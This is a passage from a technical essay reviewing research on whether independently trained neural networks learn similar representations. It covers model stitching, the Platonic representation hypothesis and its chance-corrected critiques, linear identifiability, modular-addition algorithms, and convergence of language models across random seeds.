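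The algorithm for finding the largest match starts with all the units in both layers. It removes any unit that the remaining units of the other network can't reproduce, and repeats this until nothing changes. Almost all convolutional layers had very low similarity by this measure, even though the networks differed only in their starting weights.

That result is weaker evidence for snowflakes than it looks, because the measure is all or nothing for each unit. Suppose a quarter of every unit's variance is unrelated to anything in the other network. The error in reproducing any unit is then at least half the length of its list, since √¼ = ½. For any ε below 0.5, the algorithm removes every unit, even though the networks may share most of their content. A stitching layer could still pass on the shared part.

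In *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, Johnson (2019) makes a different objection, constructing an example in which the match is 0 although the two representations are isomorphic as vector spaces. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because any two vector spaces of the same finite dimension are isomorphic, including those of networks that have learned entirely different things.

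### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) extend the Anna Karenina scenario in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, with pictures and text as shadows of the same world. The hypothesis goes further than the 2021 claim by predicting that similarity increases as models improve and by specifying what the shared representation represents.

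They measured similarity by comparing nearest neighbours. For each input, they found the k other inputs closest to it in each model, counted how many appeared in both lists, divided by k and averaged over all inputs. This score depends only on which inputs are closest to each other. If a picture's distances to three others are 1, 2 and 3 in one model and 1, 10 and 100 in another, its nearest neighbours among them are the same in both models.

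In one experiment, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training data, and grouped them by how many tasks in a standard benchmark they could solve. The models that solved more tasks had more similar representations. This sample is much broader than in the 2021 experiments, but the models aren't independent of each other. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' shared preferences and hardware may push models towards similar solutions.

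In the other main experiment, the researchers gave captions from Wikipedia to language models and the accompanying pictures to vision models, then checked whether captions with similar representations belonged to pictures with similar representations. The match with the vision models was closer for better language models. It was closest for CLIP models, which learn from captions, but weakened after they were trained further to classify ImageNet pictures. In a separate test, more detailed captions also improved the match.

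However, the scores reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. With ten neighbours per input, a picture and its caption would share fewer than two. Chance agreement among 1,024 pairs would be about 0.01, so the models have something in common. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain.

Huh and colleagues' choice of measure also matters. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that Huh's group found only "a very weak trend" with CKA, even between models of the same kind.

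### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can look more alike for two reasons unrelated to what they learned.

One is width, because unrelated units still have small covariances in a finite sample, and a wide layer has many of them. Their analysis implies that two unrelated layers, each with d independent features of equal variance, have a CKA of roughly d/(n + d) when compared on n inputs. With 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.06 for 64 features and 0.8 for 4,096. Chance agreement between lists of k nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1), regardless of width.

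The other reason is depth, because Huh and colleagues reported the highest score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. A 24-layer vision model and a 32-layer language model have 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 scores tends to be larger than the highest of 100, even if all of them are due to chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, recompute the highest score, and repeat this many times. They take roughly the 95th percentile of these scores as a threshold τ and rescale the original score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s is below τ. If s is 0.55 and τ is 0.4, the corrected score is 0.25.

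Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how closely one set of activations fits another after the best rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Results for video models were similar. Gröger and colleagues also found that models agree on which inputs are nearby, but not on the distances to them. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods, and describe it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

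Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation for this pattern. Every good model might represent an object as a sum of its attributes, such as "animal", "furry" and "outdoors", with weights that differ between models. Objects that share many attributes would then be close together in all the models, but the exact distances would vary with the weights. This would be a modest version of the Anna Karenina scenario.

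### The replies of autumn 2026

You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Neighbour lists are local and ignore exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these differences, You and colleagues compared minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs with the shortest possible total length of links. The trees cover the whole dataset, but the comparison uses only which inputs are linked. Agreement between the trees still grew with model ability after the correction for chance. When they also required the distances to agree, the trend flattened for both trees and neighbour lists. They conclude that the important distinction is between relationships and distances, not between local and global structure.

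*From Plato to Aristotle*, an October reply by Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), shows that this evidence is less global than it seems. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that the vision and language models' trees shared. The other links agreed more often than chance would predict, but their agreement had no established trend with model size.

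They mainly criticize the correction itself. Chance levels of CKA differ from layer to layer, so the layer with the highest real score may not be the one that sets the threshold. Suppose one layer of a model has a CKA of 0.55 and a chance level of 0.2, and another has a CKA of 0.5 and a chance level of 0.45. The highest score is 0.55 before shuffling and about 0.45 after, so the corrected value is 0.18. Correcting the first layer by itself would give 0.44. If larger models have more layers with high chance levels, the correction can remove a real trend.

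Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and the highest CKA, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted only in Pythia, where CKA grew faster with size than its threshold did. A version of CKA with a chance level of zero changed by at most 0.06 in any family. When the researchers fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the language model, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

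The reply leaves some questions open. On LLaMA-1, correcting every pair of layers separately before taking the highest score also reversed the trend, to −0.88, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that it wouldn't. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three model sizes each, too few to rule out chance. A few extreme activations can also reverse the surviving trends, even the neighbour results that all sides accept. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values before scaling each list of activations to the same length. When Shi and colleagues skipped the clipping for BLOOMZ at mid-depth, the trend in CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00, and the trend in shared neighbours from 0.84 to −0.92.

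How many neighbours two models share also depends on the number of inputs. With more pictures, the ten nearest ones are closer, so the models have to agree on finer distinctions. Koepke and colleagues had found that agreement between vision and language models collapses on large datasets. Shi and colleagues measured the decline for three types of pair, using up to 16,384 images. Each time the number of images quadrupled, agreement between vision and language models fell by more than half, while chance agreement would fall by three quarters. Agreement fell by about a quarter between different vision models, and hardly fell between copies of one language model trained from different seeds.

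## Must equally successful networks share a representation?

Measurements can show how similar particular networks are, but the Anna Karenina scenario is about *all* successful networks. Researchers have tested it with theorems that derive equal representations from equal predictions, and with pairs of networks that perform equally well but have different internal representations. Such a pair can refute the scenario without refuting stitching connectivity, which concerns only networks with the same architecture and training recipe.

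### Identical predictions and the final layer

Most classifiers and language models compute their answer with inner products. The network turns an input x into a list of M numbers, f(x), which is its final representation. It also has a list of M numbers, g(y), for every possible answer y. The score of an answer is f(x)·g(y), and the model converts scores to probabilities with

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), summed over all answers y′.

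Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models give identical probabilities for every input and answer, and the answers are diverse enough, then an invertible linear map turns one model's final representation into the other's. They call this linear identifiability.

The proof compares two answers, say "dog" and "cat". Dividing their probabilities cancels the sum, and taking the logarithm leaves

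log [p(dog | x) / p(cat | x)] = f(x)·(g(dog) − g(cat)).

The left side is the same for both models, so the right side must be too:

f(x)·(g(dog) − g(cat)) = f′(x)·(g′(dog) − g′(cat)).

Every pair of answers gives one such equation. Take M pairs whose differences point in independent directions in both models, and write the differences as the columns of two matrices, L and L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), so

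f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ f(x).

The matrix in front of f(x) doesn't depend on x, so the same linear map works for every input.

For example, with M = 2, one representation might be a sum-and-difference mixture of the other, as in the earlier two-unit layer. A linear stitching layer can undo this mixture exactly.

The need for M independent differences is called the diversity condition, and a classifier can meet it only if it has at least M + 1 classes. Language models have more than enough classes, since each token in the vocabulary counts as one. The smallest GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and 768 numbers in its final representation. But a standard ResNet-18 has 512 units before its output layer, and CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. Identical predictions would fix nine combinations of the 512 units and leave the other 503 directions free. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the 2021 stitching results,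 even at the last layer.

Roeder and colleagues also tested how closely real models approach this ideal. They ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2 and found much stronger linear correlations between the models' last hidden layers than between three earlier layers. In small self-supervised networks trained on CIFAR-10, linear similarity increased with the amount of data and with network width. These results fit the theorem, but it doesn't strictly apply to the four GPT-2 models because their predictions aren't identical.

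### Nearly identical predictions

The theorem's conclusion can fail when two networks' predictions differ even slightly, as those of trained networks always do. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models' predictions can be arbitrarily close even when no linear map comes near to matching their final representations.

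They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities, so unlikely answers hardly count. Suppose two models both give a picture a 99.99% probability of being a cat. The first gives "truck" 0.009% and "frog" 0.001%, and the second swaps those two probabilities. The KL divergence is only about 0.0002, but the log ratio of truck to frog is +2.2 in the first model and −2.2 in the second. The identifiability proof depends on such ratios.

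In Nielsen and colleagues' construction, each class forms a cluster near its own answer vector. The second model has the same clusters in a different arrangement. They then lengthened the answer vectors, which makes both models more confident. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average linear correlation between the final representations stayed at 0.001 or below. Two models can therefore both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss with very different final representations.

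Something similar happened in networks trained on CIFAR-10. These were ResNet-18s with only two numbers in the final representation, so the ten classes formed clusters in a plane. In one run the truck cluster lay between automobile and ship, and in another between automobile and horse. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the average linear correlation was 0.55. The two networks did about equally well, but the KL divergence of about 1.1 shows that their predictions were not nearly identical.

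A linear stitching layer at this point should also fail. It can stretch, turn, flip or shift the plane, but it can't change the order of the clusters around a circle, so at least one class would end up in the wrong region. For this architecture, the pair is evidence against stitching connectivity. The order of the clusters matters because the bottleneck has only two numbers. With the usual 512 final units, ten clusters can lie in ten independent directions, and a linear layer can map each one to the region the top network assigns to its class.

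Nielsen and colleagues also proved that two models have similar final representations if their predictions are close enough. They measured closeness with a distance that gives unlikely answers as much weight as likely ones. If two models are within ε of each other, the dissimilarity of their final representations is at most 2Mε, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. This bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), and the CIFAR-10 networks weren't that close. On an artificial task, wider networks had closer predictions and more similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues describe extending the result to earlier layers as an open problem.

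### What training adds in the hidden layers

Networks with the same outputs can have very different hidden representations unless something else constrains them. Braun and colleagues worked out every perfect solution for a two-layer linear network. For a task of placing items in a hierarchy, they picked a solution in which the items' hidden activations form the shape of an elephant. The network's outputs are still correct, even though this shape is unrelated to the hierarchy.

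Some additional requirements remove most of this freedom. If the sum of the squared weights is as small as possible, the hidden representation is unique up to a rotation or reflection. Robustness to noise in the weights also forces the representation to be specific to the task. Robustness to noisy inputs doesn't, and low generalisation error leaves the hidden representation almost completely open in this setting.

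None of these differences would cause a stitching penalty between two linear networks that compute the same function. The layers above the cut form a linear map that can produce every output the function requires, so a linear stitching layer can always map the bottom network's activations to points that yield the right outputs. The elephant example shows that equally successful networks can have representations with different geometry, but it can still be stitched without a penalty.

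#### A case where SGD makes every layer match

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, showed that SGD can select one of these possible representations. Their model is a deep linear network between two frozen, invertible matrices, which stand for the rest of a larger network. Two such networks can differ in depth, width and frozen matrices, and can even receive differently transformed versions of the same inputs, as a crude model of pictures and captions. After training, any layer of one has the same table of inner products as any layer of the other, up to a constant factor. This is a perfect form of the agreement that the Platonic representation hypothesis predicts.

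Ziyin and Chuang model the effect of SGD's small random steps as an extra penalty on the average squared gradient from individual examples. In a network with one weight per layer, the output is w₂w₁x. If the best value of w₂w₁ is 4, the weights (1, 4) and (2, 2) fit equally well. Because the labels are noisy, individual examples still have nonzero gradients at the best fit, and the average squared gradient is proportional to w₁² + w₂². This sum is 17 for (1, 4) and 8 for (2, 2), so SGD favours (2, 2). When the weights are matrices, the same penalty determines each layer up to a rotation.

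The theorem requires noise in the labels that is independent of the input, a perfect minimum and a vanishingly small step size. Ziyin and Chuang list six conditions that break it:

- a penalty on large weights
- training in a continuous flow instead of random steps, which makes the result depend on the starting weights
- different transformations of the labels
- convergence to a point that isn't a global minimum
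- features that only one network's data contains
- solutions too sharp for SGD to settle in at its step size.

The first condition alone excludes the 2021 ResNets, whose training included such a penalty.

That condition is compatible with the result that the smallest weights make a representation unique, because the smallest-weight representation depends on how the inputs are presented. With the smallest weights, two networks of equal depth would match at corresponding layers if their inputs were identical, but not if their inputs were transformed differently.

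The theorem also implies that all the layers within one network have the same geometry, and Ziyin and Chuang explain that the middle layers become rotations that do little meaningful computation. Real image classifiers don't have this property. In a ResNet-50, for example, the classes become steadily easier to separate from block to block. The proof shows that SGD can favour shared representations for reasons unrelated to the task, but it doesn't describe how image networks come to share theirs.

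### One hundred language models with the same test score

An older experiment shows that networks with the same test score can still differ greatly. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a new output layer and the order of the training examples.

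Every copy was between 83.6% and 84.8% accurate on 9,815 ordinary test pairs. On average, two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers, they would have agreed about 72% of the time.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. A model that relies on it will conclude from "the doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs that swap subject and object this way, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%; guessing would give 50%.

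Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, took the ten best and ten worst copies on this type of shortcut and joined them in pairs. They used no stitching layer, reasoning that copies with the same pretrained weights still have their units in the same order. At early cuts, joining any two copies barely reduced accuracy on the ordinary task. When the bottom copy supplied more than three quarters of the layers, joining a good copy to a bad one reduced accuracy significantly, while joining two from the same group still barely reduced it.

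This doesn't refute stitching connectivity, which allows a trained linear layer that might fix the mismatch between late layers. Whether it refutes the broader claim depends on what counts as success. All 100 copies are equally successful on the ordinary test, yet they have at least two kinds of late layers that don't fit together as they stand. If success also requires doing well on HANS, the worst copies have failed and the claim doesn't cover them. But even the best copies did only modestly better than guessing on the swapped sentences, so few of the 100 would count as successful by that standard.

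Brown and colleagues also compared small language models with two different activation functions, GeLU and SoLU, which earlier work had found to perform about equally well on a range of tasks. With a trained linear stitching layer, GeLU early layers feeding into SoLU late layers had a lower loss than the reverse. Both mixed stitches had a higher loss than a GeLU model stitched to itself, so difficulty in training the stitching layer doesn't fully explain their worse performance. The models had only three or four layers, but the results suggest that two networks can perform equally well without being equally easy to stitch in both directions.

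### Two ways to add on a clock

Some tasks are simple enough for researchers to work out a network's whole method. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Networks with 100% accuracy appeared to use different algorithms, depending on their width and how strongly they used attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to combine its inputs.

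A 12-hour clock illustrates both algorithms. To add 8 and 6, the Clock algorithm places them at 240° and 180° and adds the angles to get 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, the position of 2. This requires the network to multiply activations. The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two positions on the circle. The midpoint lies in the direction of 210°, and doubling that angle also gives 420°. A network can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs.

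The Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 8 and 2 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 9 and 3, although the answers are 10 and 0. Networks compensate by using several circles that put the numbers in different orders. One Pizza network was 32.8% accurate when Zhong and colleagues let it use only one circle, and 91.4% accurate with three.

#### Different algorithms or one?

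Two later papers dispute that the algorithms are really different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) describes both as versions of one strategy based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to numbers that are close together on its circle, and the groups together single out one number.

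In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. They grouped all the neurons that use the same circle and compared the groups' activations just before the first ReLU after attention. In both the Clock and the Pizza network, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the inputs formed the same disc. They concluded that the Clock algorithm, as originally described, doesn't arise naturally in practice.

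The two networks differ in how much the correct answer's score depends on the difference between the two inputs. Zhong and colleagues had measured the score's independence from that difference on a scale from 0 to 1, and found 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. Whether the networks count as the same therefore depends on the level of description. A more abstract description makes the broad claim easier to defend, but less informative about the activations that a stitching layer has to translate.

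Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did find a different geometry in a simpler network, which receives the two numbers' embeddings (the lists of activations that represent them) side by side. If α and β are the positions of the two numbers on a circle, this network's representation amounts to

(cos α, sin α, cos β, sin β),

whereas the disc contains only the sums

(cos α + cos β, sin α + sin β).

A linear layer can add the four values to produce the disc, but it can't recover them from the disc, just as it couldn't recover a pair of numbers from their sum. These networks have different architectures, so they are evidence against the broad claim, but the conjecture about stitching connectivity doesn't apply to them.

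#### A possible failure within one architecture

Differences in the choice of circles could make stitching difficult even between two networks with the same architecture. Suppose one network puts the number t at 30° × t on the clock face, and the other puts it at 150° × t. Both arrangements work for addition, but a linear stitching layer can't reorder the numbers around the circle. If it passes the second network's circle unchanged to the first network's late layers, they will treat every number t as 5t. The stitched network will then output 10 for 1 + 1.

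There are 29 possible circles for sums modulo 59, and McCracken and colleagues' abstract algorithm uses a random selection of them. If two networks each used three random circles, there would be a 71% chance that they shared none. If the embeddings contained only these circles, two networks with none in common could not be stitched after the embedding layer. Real embeddings have 128 numbers for each of only 59 inputs, so a stitching layer might still exploit small leftovers, and only an experiment could settle whether it would. The conjecture covers only "natural" architectures and data distributions, and this example suggests why it needs that restriction.

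### The same picture from different parts

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs that pixel's colour, so the complete picture shows the network's behaviour on every input.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and an evolutionary algorithm produced variations on them. Kumar and colleagues converted this network to a standard layered form without changing its calculations. They then took a second network with the same layers and random initial weights, and trained it with SGD to reproduce the skull. The two networks' pictures are effectively identical.

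Each hidden unit can also be drawn as a picture of its activation at every position. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the SGD network, the two halves don't match until the output layer, and the hidden layers contain many irregular patterns. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can open the mouth or make the skull wink, while such changes in the SGD network only distort the output.

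The SGD network might contain the same orderly features in a mixed form. To check this, Kumar and colleagues also looked at the main directions of variation in each layer and changed the weights in random directions, and the SGD network still looked disorganised. Symmetry partly supports their view, because any weighted sum of symmetric patterns is symmetric. To the extent that the evolved network's layers are symmetric, a linear layer can't turn them into the SGD network's lopsided patterns. But a linear layer might be able to turn the SGD network's patterns into the evolved network's, and a stitch could work without reproducing every pattern.

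This is evidence against the claim that *all* successful networks share a representation, but not against stitching connectivity. Only one of the two networks was trained with SGD, and two SGD-trained networks might match each other well. The skull is also a small, hand-picked example, though Kumar and colleagues report similar results for two other pictures.

A harder test set couldn't distinguish these networks, because their outputs already match at every pixel. They differ in how their outputs change when their weights change. Kumar and colleagues argue that this difference affects a network's ability to learn and to create new pictures. By that standard, the SGD network is less successful.

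### Language models from many seeds

Training a language model many times is expensive, so large comparisons between seeds are fairly recent. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs to the Pythia family of language models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. It reports that the models' performance, intermediate representations and weights during training are largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

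In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured the KL divergence between the predictions of language models trained with different random seeds and found four phases of training. The predictions start out nearly uniform, converge sharply, diverge sharply and then slowly converge again. Larger models reconverge faster, and smaller ones never reconverge.

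Representations of frequent tokens and function words, such as "the" and "of", converge more reliably than those of rare tokens and content words. This limits what linear identifiability can explain about language models. Language models have enough possible answers to meet the diversity condition, but the proof requires them to agree on the probability ratios between all answers, including rare ones.

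Networks can also end up with a similar overall structure after developing differently. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how a small language model's parts respond to different patterns of tokens during training. Four seeds produced maps with very similar large-scale structure, including a group that the paper calls the spacing fin. In two of the seeds, but not the other two, tokens broke away from the main body of the map as the fin developed.

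These studies support a loose form of convergence among models trained with the same recipe. They don't show that the models' layers are interchangeable, because models can have similar predictions or similar maps and still have a high stitching penalty.

### How much should success include?

Raising the standard of success each time a counterexample appears can protect the broad claim, but the claim becomes true by definition if the standard rises until only networks with similar internals can meet it. For example, adding HANS to the tests excludes BERT models that rely on word overlap, and requiring adaptability excludes the disorganised skull network.

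Almudévar and Ortega offer a way to set the standard independently. They show that agreement on detailed labels carries over to coarser ones, which also ranks tasks by how much information about the input they require. Reconstructing the input requires the most. On a less demanding task, each network can discard different details that don't affect the answer. On this account, equally successful networks must share more as the task gets more detailed, and they need to share very little to predict a ten-class label.

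In the earlier example with inputs a, b and s, both networks were correct on every possible input, so testing them further on the same task could not tell them apart. If we instead asked for the value of a and retrained only the layers after the first, only the network whose first layer passes on a and b could learn the task, because the other network's first layer passes on just s.
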